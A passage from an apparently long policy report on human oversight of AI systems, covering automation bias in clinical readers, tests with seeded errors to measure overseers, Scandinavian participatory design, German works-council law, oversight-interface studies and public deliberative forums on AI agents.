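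If later experiments confirm the difference, a regulator could require hospitals to tell nurses what happened to the patients they ranked. This would be feasible in triage, where the outcome is often known within hours, but much harder in recruitment, because an employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Showing the AI's confidence helped less than one might expect. In the knee study, the screen showed a confidence level with a colour bar, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Yet the AI misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25 per cent.

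The team therefore estimated what would happen if the software withheld its diagnosis in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77 and total mistakes from 290 to 265, although clinicians would have lost 27 corrections. But the researchers used the same readings to choose the range and to calculate the benefit, which makes the estimate optimistic, and no clinician used the modified system. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a separate simulation study, found that withholding poor predictions helped when the person was better than the software, but that showing all predictions was preferable when the software was better.

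Another approach is to make the overseer decide before seeing the AI's answer. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* says that people who have seen a recommendation tend to start from it and look for evidence that fits. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites two studies in which deciding first improved how people worked with algorithms. However, deciding first takes longer. In the knee study, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 with it. If they had to reach their own diagnosis first, they would lose the 4.6 seconds the AI saved them and need a little longer to compare the answers. The specialists would lose almost nothing, because the AI had hardly sped them up.

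So deciding first and withholding unreliable output seem more likely to improve detection, both by keeping the AI's answer from the person for a while. The evidence for either is thin. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* maps the published reviews in this field and found that they mostly recommend countermeasures without assessing whether those countermeasures work. A standard that made one of these features compulsory today would be based on a guess.

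### In defence of oversight duties

Green's criticism concerns a person who judges each output as it appears, and most of the experiments put people in that position. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes this role, in which nothing happens until the person contributes, from supervision, in which the system runs without her and she can step in to change or stop it. The line between the two roles falls between adjacent levels on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, although the person's task is different at each. At the lower level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it allows her a limited time to veto.

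Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a supervisor who is prepared and able to intervene, whereas many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor can watch the system live, review its decisions later, or set limits on it in advance. Only live monitoring requires her to catch an error within seconds. Someone who reviews a month of triage rankings might notice that patients who speak little English are repeatedly placed near the bottom, a pattern that a nurse looking at one patient could hardly see.

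This is a good reason not to generalize from the knee and breast scan results to all oversight. But it doesn't show that supervisors succeed, because people monitoring a live system still face the limits on attention that Bainbridge described. The same nurse may also have both roles, and if she has approved hundreds of rankings one by one, she may be slow to conclude that the whole system is faulty. Baum and Laux see such double roles as a problem designers have to solve.

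Another defence is that a person should be involved even if she catches no errors, because someone who loses a benefit or a job should be able to put their case to a human being. Green accepts that some decisions call for individual judgement, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. I find this defence convincing as an argument for a right to a hearing, but it doesn't entitle an agency to tell the public that the hearing makes the system accurate. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, to describe the habit of reassuring people that there is a "human in the loop" without evidence that this person has any effect. They propose to survey and observe people who do this work, and to study how often they overrule the AI.

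The professionals most confident in oversight still want proof that it works. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society thinks decades of research have shown how to design systems that people can oversee, and it recommends features such as explanations and confidence levels. But for safety-critical uses, it would still require developers to demonstrate, with representative users in realistic conditions, that operators can detect the AI's failures and take over in time, even when distracted or inattentive. Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before adoption. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which would be a start.

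### A test with known errors

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer but not whether she can do the job. He would rely instead on contracts that make the provider pay if oversight fails. But a regulator can measure an overseer's ability, at least in part, by giving her outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many she corrects. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial AI software, which had marked at least one non-existent aneurysm in half of the scans.

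For the triage system, a regulator might require the following (the wording and figures are invented):

> At least 40 triage nurses who did not help develop the system shall each review its rankings of 160 recorded patients, eight of whom it has ranked wrongly. Half of the nurses, chosen at random, shall use the interface with the feature under test, and the other half shall use it without the feature. The provider shall report the share of wrong rankings the nurses corrected, the share of correct rankings they made wrong, and the time they took. The provider shall repeat the test after any update that changes the rankings, using errors made by the new version.

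Each group of 20 nurses would see 160 wrong rankings. If the feature raised detection from 60 to 75 per cent, about 150 wrong rankings per group would give an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. This calculation treats the encounters as independent, but each nurse contributes eight, so the two groups need at least 40 nurses in total. A third group that ranked the patients without the system would show whether the nurses missed errors because the cases were hard or because the software had misled them.

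The provider shouldn't choose the errors used in the test, since it could pick obvious ones. An independent examiner could draw them from the system's record of real mistakes. The test would still leave out kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

Rare errors are a bigger difficulty. If the system ranked one patient in 1,000 wrongly, a nurse would have to review 8,000 rankings to see eight errors, so the test has to make errors more common than they are in practice. Nurses who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. Their test results are therefore likely to be an upper limit on the share of errors they would catch at work.

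Hospitals could get a more realistic figure by occasionally inserting a fictitious patient into the live queue and revealing the error as soon as the nurse had responded to it or missed it. This would also give nurses the feedback that most experiments leave out. But it would take nursing time, and a nurse who suspected a test might dismiss a real patient as a fake. The software would also have to remove each fictitious patient from the queue before anyone's treatment was delayed.

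Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive, so a regulator might accept a smaller test for minor changes. But it couldn't safely skip retesting altogether, because nurses learn where a system tends to fail, and a new version may fail elsewhere. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants developers to retrain operators every time the software changes, and the test would show whether the retraining had worked.

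An update can also make useful oversight harmful. Suppose nurses correct 60 per cent of wrong rankings and change 1 per cent of right ones to wrong ones. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they remove three errors per 100 patients and add about one. If an update cuts the system's error rate to 1 per cent and the nurses behave as before, they remove 0.6 and still add about one. Unless the errors they remove are much more serious than those they add, the hospital should stop asking them to check every ranking. It could have them rank only the patients about whom the system is least certain, without seeing its answer first, and test that arrangement in the same way.

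## Operators and domain experts as authors of requirements

In tests like these, nurses react to an interface that somebody else has designed. They also know things its designers need to know, such as which wrong rankings would endanger a patient and how many interruptions they can handle on a busy shift. Whether this knowledge shapes the interface depends partly on how much power the nurses have. An employer may ask for their opinion, include them in the project team, or need their consent before it can introduce the system. Scandinavian workers tried several of these arrangements in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers began using computers to plan work.

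### A seat in the project group

In 1974 the Swedish State Railways told a union that a computer system called ISA-KLAR would plan the work at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system would break each repair into tiny steps and tell the worker to fetch two tools, crawl into position, remove a cotter pin, and so on. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, recounts what happened next. (Ehn was one of the researchers who advised the union.)

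Management put at least one union representative in each project group, but the representatives had almost no influence. The groups discussed technical details and never raised the basic question of how the shop should plan its work. After two years the union began its own investigation, with 14 participants. It first asked the researchers only to check the system's timings for each task. In discussion they agreed that the real danger was that the system would take the skill out of the job. If the researchers had only checked the timings, they would have helped to perfect a system that the workers didn't want.

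The union then demanded that management stop the project until they had agreed on its design and use. Management gave way and set up two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The repair workers did most of the design, and a technical specialist made only minor adjustments. They proposed that everyone learn every task, from dismantling to final assembly, and that teams plan their own work. Ehn cites a later report that found a lasting effect on the shop, though by then the shop also had a new managing director who largely shared the union's view of efficient organisation. Ehn openly sided with the unions, and his account doesn't establish whether the workers' plan was faster or cheaper than the computer's.

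In 1978 the union drew on its experience to demand that, in future projects, it approve the design methods and the employer count the cost of a separate union investigation as part of the investment. The first project groups had failed because management had all the expertise and set the agenda, and these process requirements, written by operators, addressed that problem. Researchers on a later project at the Danish labour inspectorate met the same problem in a milder form. In *Co-operative Design*, a conference paper from 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues admit "how easily we can all be seduced by a friendly atmosphere" until questions of power arise. Inspectorate staff also had trouble getting time off from their normal work to take part.

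### What the graphic workers built

The best-known Scandinavian project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986. Computers were about to take over page make-up and image processing at newspapers, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted tools that would preserve its members' skills. According to Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, about fifteen people took part, including five union members who worked with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus.

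The researchers first described the work in diagrams of data and information flows, which the graphic workers found hard to use. They made more progress with mock-ups. The group made computer mice out of wood and a laser printer out of cardboard, drew menus on paper, and pasted sequences of screen images on the wall. The workers laid out pages with this equipment as if it were real. A skilled typographer may be unable to explain how she crops a picture but can show at once that a menu gets in her way. The mock-ups also let the workers try out a job that did not exist yet, which an interview about their current job could not have done.

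From these sessions the group wrote a requirement specification for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing. It is less clear how much of the specification reached the product. *Bringing Design to Software* credits UTOPIA with a working system, called TIPS, that several newspapers tested and another company eventually bought. Lundin, however, describes TIPS as the manufacturer's own development project, with which UTOPIA cooperated. Bødker and colleagues, who worked on UTOPIA, mention a pilot installation of the image-processing part at the newspaper Aftonbladet, but say the main results were the experience and the methods rather than the tool.

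The project also published the requirements in 1983 as guidelines on what workers should demand of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Even if a manufacturer ignores such requirements, they can affect what its customers buy when those customers have to negotiate with their staff.

UTOPIA had unusually favourable conditions. The state provided most of the money, the manufacturer was state-owned, and Aftonbladet was a Social Democratic newspaper. Lundin adds that the graphic workers' unions were unusually intellectual, radical and interested in technology. The researchers had hoped to establish a new Scandinavian model of technological development. It did not spread, which they blamed on a lack of cooperation between unions. The design group included no journalists, although the system would change their work too.

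TCO, a Swedish union confederation representing 1.3 million white-collar workers, reached far more products with a much narrower aim. It certified computer equipment that met its standards, and manufacturers complied because the label helped them sell. By 2000, Bødker and colleagues report, more than 100 million people had a certified computer or screen, most of them without knowing that a union was behind the label. One label could not cover interfaces for triage or page make-up in the same way, because they have to fit a particular job, whereas a laboratory can measure a screen's properties without knowing what job its user does.

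### From a right to be told to a right to refuse

The Scandinavian unions also won legal rights over new systems, though weaker ones than they wanted. Under a central agreement of 1975, Norwegian employers had to tell workers' representatives about planned computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect. A Swedish law that took effect in 1977 went further by making employers negotiate before major changes. But Ehn explains that the employer decided if the talks failed, so the union could argue against a bad interface and delay it but couldn't refuse it.

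German works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, have a stronger right. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed" as "suitable", so the employer's intentions don't matter. In 2018 the court applied this even to a spreadsheet for recording attendance. A triage system that logs which nurse overrode which ranking would clearly qualify. (Public hospitals have staff councils, which come under separate laws.)

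If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and its decision replaces their agreement. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or have the labour court appoint one. The council therefore doesn't have an absolute veto, but the employer can't go ahead alone, and a court can order it to stop if it tries.

The council can also get technical help from an outside expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, though the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. German councils thus have something close to what the Örebro union demanded in 1978.

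This right is a weak basis for setting interface requirements because it protects employees from surveillance, not from interfaces that are hard to work with. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court declined to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into. The right likewise wouldn't cover an agent with terrible approval prompts if the employer had no access to its records. Even where the right applies, the board can use it to rule on what the system records about nurses, but not on whether the screen must show the age of a patient's vital signs. A council can still offer concessions on recording in exchange for changes to the display.

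Section 91 of the same Act comes closer to interface design. It lets the council demand a remedy when a change at work places a particular burden on employees and obviously contradicts established findings in ergonomics. Such a contradiction is hard to show for AI systems, because ergonomists have so far established little about them.

The right over monitoring can also conflict with good oversight. To find out whether nurses catch wrong rankings, a hospital has to record what they do. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a method for writing requirements about monitoring people that can identify such conflicts before anyone builds the system. Its example is a factory that tracks workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas. The requirement has to follow a fixed sentence structure and list everyone it affects. Each affected person then picks the value most at stake from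 a list of 56 and gives a reason. The worker chooses freedom, the manager chooses authority, and the product owner, who wants to keep workers safe, chooses protection. The software places these values on a map from earlier psychological research and measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the worker's and the manager's values is 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, while the distance between the manager's and the product owner's is about 0.27.

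Pfister and colleagues offer the score as a rough guide to what people should discuss, not as a way to resolve the conflict. In the hospital's case, a works agreement could resolve it by letting the hospital report the total number of errors the nurses caught and forbidding it to use the records against any individual. That would protect the nurses and still provide the figure needed for the test.

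### Graders who kept grading

Legal rights give operators a say but don't specify what they should ask for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held to find out what experts want from an oversight interface. The 12 participants had experience of grading student work, six in computer science and six in psychology. They worked in groups of three, and each group met twice for two hours.

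The participants first supervised an AI system that had graded two exercises, with 41 answers to each. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer, and worked from printed sheets. Most started to grade every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. They soon found this hopeless and reported feeling frustrated, bored and useless. One psychologist said she knew she was meant to oversee the AI, but had fallen back into her old habits because of how the answers were laid out.

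From the discussions, the researchers identified four requirements:

- The interface should make the overseer's role and responsibilities clear.
- It should give her insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions.
- It should let her contribute something meaningful.
- It should let her exchange views with colleagues and with the AI.

The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it encouraged people to regrade everything. All four added ways to sort or group the answers, so that the overseer could start with the ones that most needed review. Participants also asked for confidence scores and explanations. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another wanted a cartoon penguin that danced when a student did well.

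Removing the accept button is a good example of what operators can contribute. An engineer would probably have included the button without questioning it, but people who had just failed at the task noticed how it affected them. Other requests are more doubtful. In the experiments on medical images, confidence scores and explanations did little to help clinicians catch errors. Some participants wanted to discuss decisions with a human-like AI and share responsibility with it, which Faas and colleagues warn could make people rely on it too much.

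What people find meaningful can also skew their oversight. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, and another said that too many points did a student no harm. Their group proposed looking for students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. An interface built around that preference would catch marks that were too low but leave most of the overly generous ones uncorrected.

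The study recorded what participants experienced and wanted, but did not count how many of the AI's errors they found. None of them oversaw AI for a living, and they did the task only once. The 12 design considerations from the workshops are also far from being requirements, because each is an instruction to "consider" something, which an inspector could not check.

### Three months of reading chats

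In a later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months observing eight tutors whose job included overseeing an AI learning assistant. The tutors worked on a university statistics course where 159 students used the assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

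By the first workshop, the tutors had come to see the task as a chore. The workload was manageable and they could do it their own way, but the conversations were repetitive and nobody knew whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes at once.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors liked it, but still found the work repetitive |
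| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors praised it; questionnaire ratings of connection did not improve |
| Inbox with responses to their comments | Welcome, but tutors wanted responses more often |
| Option to save a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some used it to intervene more directly; one used it to send corrections to the AI |
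| One revision of the assistant, based on their comments | Tutors still doubted that their work had a continuing effect |

The sharing page shows how hard it is to learn from what users say. In the workshop, tutors said it gave them a sense of community, but in the questionnaire all but one rated their connection to other people during the oversight task the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature may have made the tutors notice what they had been missing. It is also possible that people are kinder about a feature in a group discussion than on a form. By contrast, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery in the questionnaires.

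The most useful finding is that the tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, which no feature could fix. One tutor noticed that he had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but somebody has to choose it and take responsibility for it. If nobody does, each tutor decides for the students whose conversations they read. Nobody can measure how many errors the tutors catch either, because there is no agreement on what an error is.

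Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks, when their own coursework was probably getting heavier. Because all six changes were introduced together, nobody can tell which of them raised the tutors' sense of mastery. Like the workshops, the study measured how the work felt rather than how well the tutors did it. How the work feels still matters for oversight, since people who think their comments are pointless will probably stop reading carefully. But nobody has yet tested whether people catch more errors when the work is more satisfying.

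### Liking an interface and working well with it

The main difficulty with letting operators choose an interface is that they sometimes prefer one they perform worse with. Display design specialists Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens pointed this out in *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them* (1995) and argued that designers should not treat users' preferences as a substitute for measuring their performance.

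In 1994, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy looked at 113 comparisons from 57 studies and found that users preferred the system with which they were more efficient in about three-quarters of them. A hospital that chose between two screens only by asking its nurses would therefore do much better than by tossing a coin, but it would still choose the worse screen about one time in four.

The odds may be worse for oversight, because people notice when a screen is slow or awkward but not when they have missed an error. In the knee-scan study, none of the clinicians interviewed believed that the AI had misled them. Similarly, a nurse who accepts a wrong ranking experiences a smooth, quick decision and may credit the interface for it.

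*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. These obstacles reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If they had chosen the interface themselves, they would probably have rejected the most effective protection. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and professionals might judge differently, but the clinicians' confidence that they had not been misled gives little reason to expect that.

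Preferences still matter, because people find ways around tools they dislike, as the lorry drivers did when they switched off their automatic brakes. In an invented example, nurses correct 75 per cent of wrong rankings with a design they dislike and 60 per cent with one they like, but those who bypass the disliked design correct only 40 per cent. If a share b of the nurses bypass it, the group corrects 75 − 35b per cent, so the disliked design is better as long as b is below 15/35, or about 43 per cent. A one-hour laboratory test would not reveal b, but a trial over several weeks could.

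Experts should therefore decide what a good interface has to achieve, and a test should decide which design achieves it. For the triage system, a requirement might read as follows (the wording and figures are invented):

> At least 12 working triage nurses from three hospitals shall list the wrong rankings that would most endanger patients, and state how many alerts an hour they can respond to. The provider shall test each candidate design on errors from that list, over at least four weeks of use. It shall adopt the design that lets nurses correct the most errors without exceeding the stated number of alerts, and shall publish which design the nurses preferred.

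The nurses' list would keep the provider from testing only on errors that are easy to spot. Their limit on alerts is partly a prediction about performance, which the test can check. It is also a working condition, so they can reasonably expect a say in it even if they could handle more alerts.

### Whose job and whose risk

Even this limited role gives experts some room to pursue their own interests. UTOPIA set out to protect graphic workers' jobs, and the Örebro union demanded that new systems not reduce the need for skilled repairers. These are legitimate aims for a union, but an interface that preserves skilled work is not necessarily the one with the fewest errors. Members of a profession may also describe a task as too delicate to automate because they don't want to lose it. Asking experts to name specific hazards, as in the triage requirement, makes this harder because others can check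 whether the hazards are real.

Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. The graphic workers' unions were unusually interested in technology, and the tutors were advanced students in computing and related fields. An interface that suits them may baffle a nurse who dislikes computers and was working the night shift when the hospital asked for volunteers. In aviation, it is similarly unclear which pilots are representative. A hospital could draw names from its rota and pay for the hours, which would also solve the workload problem the Danish inspectors had.

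Experts know the job as it was before automation, and some of that knowledge no longer applies. The graders' instinct to read every answer made sense when they were responsible for every mark, but was useless when they had 15 seconds for each. Cognitive task analysis can also collect outdated knowledge, because it asks people about past cases. UTOPIA's mock-ups and the 2025 workshops reduced this problem by having people try the new job before they said what they needed. The eight tutors needed longer, and worked for several weeks before they stopped treating their disagreements as matters of opinion and asked for a shared standard.

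The hardest objection to answer is that the people who bear the consequences have no say in the requirements. Both studies of oversight interfaces left out the students whose marks or lessons were at stake. The tutors wanted more contact with the students, but that would also have told them more about who had written which question, and nobody had asked the students whether they wanted that.

In the triage example, nurses who set a limit on alerts could end up deciding whether to accept more missed cases, which isn't their decision to make. In the earlier calculation, the stricter alert setting cut alerts from about 1,750 to 470 but missed 53 more deteriorating patients. If the nurses say they can handle 500 alerts, they have in effect chosen the stricter setting. They may be right about what they can handle, but the hospital could also hire more nurses or buy better software. The patients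 might well prefer either option to the extra missed cases, but they have had no chance to say so.

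## What the public can contribute and through which processes

Patients could get that chance in several ways. Anyone may comment on a draft European standard, but few patients know such drafts exist. Other processes recruit ordinary people or reserve seats for them. Four of these have produced enough evidence to compare: a forum at which technology companies asked the public about AI agents, two British citizens' juries on whether decisions made by software must be explained, a US regulator's tests of mortgage forms, and the US Access Board, a federal agency that reserves seats for people with disabilities.

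| Process | Who takes part | What comes out | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on AI agents | 503 people in India and the United States | Opinions before and after discussion | Nobody |
| Juries on explanation | 36 people in the UK | Votes and the reasons for them | Nobody, though a regulator used them |
| Tests of mortgage forms | Over 100 people in early rounds, 858 in a final study | Evidence of which form people understand | The regulator decides, then lenders must comply |
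| Access Board | 25 members, at least seven of them with disabilities | Accessibility standards | Federal agencies, for the technology they buy and use |

All four processes face the same objections. Whoever pays for the process usually chooses the questions. The public's answers tend to be too general to specify a design. Often nobody has a duty to act on them, and the product may have changed by the time the answers arrive.

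### What a briefed public wanted from AI agents

In November 2025, researchers at Stanford University held the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. In a deliberative forum of this kind, a recruited sample of the public learns about a subject, discusses the trade-offs and then gives its judgement. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked the materials for balance.

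*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of earlier events on the same online platform, explains that polling firms recruit the participants, who are paid and meet by video in groups of typically 5–12. Software chairs the meetings, managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members, and intervening if someone is abusive. Each group also agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

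Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred it to ask about their culture instead of guessing from their location or language.

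Alongside the Forum, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed over a thousand people from several regions of the world in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this makes them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Three-quarters of respondents said automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important.

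The survey and the Forum produced similar findings, but they are not fully independent, because the Project developed its questions with the Forum, advised the Forum, and helped check the Forum's briefing.

People's wish to be asked is also hard to reconcile with how readily Claude Code users approved prompts or turned them off. The setting may partly explain the difference, since a programmer can often undo a change to her code more easily than a patient can undo a medical decision. But the survey presented slower work as the only drawback of asking permission, although people also check less carefully when they see too many prompts. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* acknowledges that more oversight takes more effort. A respondent who knew how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers had caught might still have wanted an agent to ask first, but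 perhaps only about a few actions.

### How far discussion changes opinions

Meta and the same Stanford researchers held a separate forum on AI glasses that month. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) details the results for the 319 American participants, who rated three ways the glasses could select what to record.

| The glasses should | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
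|---|---|---|---|---|
| always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| work out what to capture, but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| process under the user's control and capture only on her instruction | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Support for full user control rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent, while the share who had no opinion or didn't answer fell from 10.0 to 1.9 per cent. Among those with an opinion, support rose from about 81 to about 87 per cent. Discussion seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds, and it strengthened a view most of the others already held.

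A control group can show whether people would have changed their minds anyway, perhaps because of something in the news. The organisers surveyed one before and after the event, but their report compares the two groups' opinions only at the start, when they were similar on nearly every proposal. So the table shows how participants' opinions changed, but not how much of the change the discussion caused.

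Participants learned more about vocabulary than about how AI works. The share who could identify a correct definition of a hallucination, in which a language model makes something up, rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Only 13 per cent could say afterwards what kind of data such models use, about the same share as before. Participants may still be able to judge whether a stranger's glasses should be allowed to record them, but their limited technical knowledge is a good reason not to ask them which warning light would work.

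The forum also asked participants who should decide how people use the glasses, a version of this report's central question. For workplaces and schools, 80 per cent of the Americans wanted the workplace or school to decide, up from 63 per cent before the discussion. For public places, 68 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves, 39 per cent wanted the government to decide and 24 per cent wanted companies to decide. They could support more than one option. Indian participants slightly preferred government rules in public places, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology*. A single global setting chosen by the manufacturer would therefore not suit either country very well.

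### From an opinion to a setting

These results are hard to turn into interface requirements. "Ask before high-risk actions" doesn't specify which actions are high-risk or what the prompt must show. The problem is clearer in the figures for the glasses. After the discussion, 85.5 per cent supported capture only on the user's instruction, and 46.0 per cent supported glasses that choose what to capture and then ask. These shares add up to 131.5 per cent, so at least 31 per cent of participants supported both. An engineer can't build both as the default, so she would need to know which one people would choose if they had to give up the other.

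Organisers could get more usable answers by asking people to choose between outcomes. For the triage alert, members could compare the false alarms and missed patients at the sensitive and stricter settings. The stricter setting spares nurses about 23 false alarms for each extra patient it misses, so a member who picks the sensitive setting would accept more than 23 false alarms to avoid one miss. She wouldn't have to think of a ratio herself. Choices between other pairs of settings would narrow the range of ratios she might accept, and the hospital could adopt the median member's answer.

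The members would need honest figures on how nurses respond to frequent alerts, and a chance to ask what those figures leave out. Sample size also affects how clear the result is. With 300 randomly chosen members, the margin of error on an evenly split vote is about six percentage points, so a 60 to 40 vote would show a clear majority but a 52 to 48 vote would not.

### Whose questions, and who has to answer them

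The companies had commercial reasons for joining the Forum on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the launch announcement, promised that the Forum would build trust, help develop industry standards, and improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want. Meta lists two guiding questions. One is how people should use AI agents, and the other, which would serve equally well for market research, is where users see the most value in them.

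A sponsor may also benefit from a forum even if it changes nothing in response. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta's forums included surveys of ten national samples about AI's effect on their lives. The share who saw it as positive rose after the discussion in all ten, including from 38 to 47 per cent in the American sample of 2025. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that participants who had learned about government uses of AI, including parole decisions, were more supportive of them (summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). People may well have good reasons to change their minds this way, but a company that wants the public to view AI more favourably has a reason to hold forums whatever it does with the results.

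Neither Meta's account of the Forum nor Stanford's names a product that changed because of it. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Stanford scheduled a symposium for July 2026 that was meant to produce guidelines for agents and recommendations for the industry. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes the symposium as an invitation-only meeting of industry leaders and experts, so specialists would decide there what followed from the opinions the public gave at the Forum.

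Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, argues that the public should define values and priorities and leave experts to implement them, which is a defensible division of work. But in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) concedes that organisations saw many early experiments with public input as "nice to have" and kept them away from their main decisions. Alice Siu, one of the Forum's organisers, wrote two months before it took place that voluntary experiments were not enough. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) wants policymakers to give companies incentives to hold such forums.

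An incentive to hold a forum doesn't oblige anyone to respond to it. A rule could do that without giving participants control of the product (the wording and figures are invented):

> Within 90 days of a forum's report, each sponsor shall publish a response to every proposal that at least two-thirds of participants supported. In the response, the sponsor shall state what it will change and when, or explain why it will change nothing.

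An auditor could check this in an hour. But it would have little effect if the sponsor had chosen only proposals it was comfortable with, so an independent body should write the agenda. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both governments and the leading AI companies.

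Public money and a real bill don't guarantee a response either. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on Colorado's AI law, which regulated software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics included the duties of developers and deployers, which are much closer to requirements than general attitudes to agents are. But Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by June 2026, as Rose notes. The Colorado sample was also small, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question, which is too wide to show legislators which side had a majority.

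### Juries on accuracy and explanation

Citizens' juries are smaller and spend longer on fewer questions. In early 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

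The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they chose between three systems. One was less accurate than human experts but gave full explanations of its decisions, one was as accurate as the experts and gave partial explanations, and one was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations.

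Jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis can kill and that a stroke patient gains little from knowing how the software recognised her stroke, whereas a rejected job applicant who learns why can improve her next application. They also thought that explanations would help people find and correct bias in a system.

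The jurors' answer is more specific than the Forum's support for transparency, because they had to choose between accuracy and explanation. It suggests that requiring the same explanation from all high-risk systems would suit some uses badly, and that many patients would not want a less accurate triage ranking to get a better explanation. It doesn't establish what the nurse needs, because she, unlike the patients, has to decide whether to follow the ranking.

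But the sponsors had fixed the trade-off in advance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many decisions based on well-organised records, a model simple enough to understand can be about as accurate as an opaque one. If that is true of recruitment, the jurors were choosing between accuracy and explanations when a competent developer could offer both. They also hoped that explanations would expose bias, but this is a prediction rather than a value judgement, so an experiment can test it. In the study of biased medical software described earlier, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the bias.

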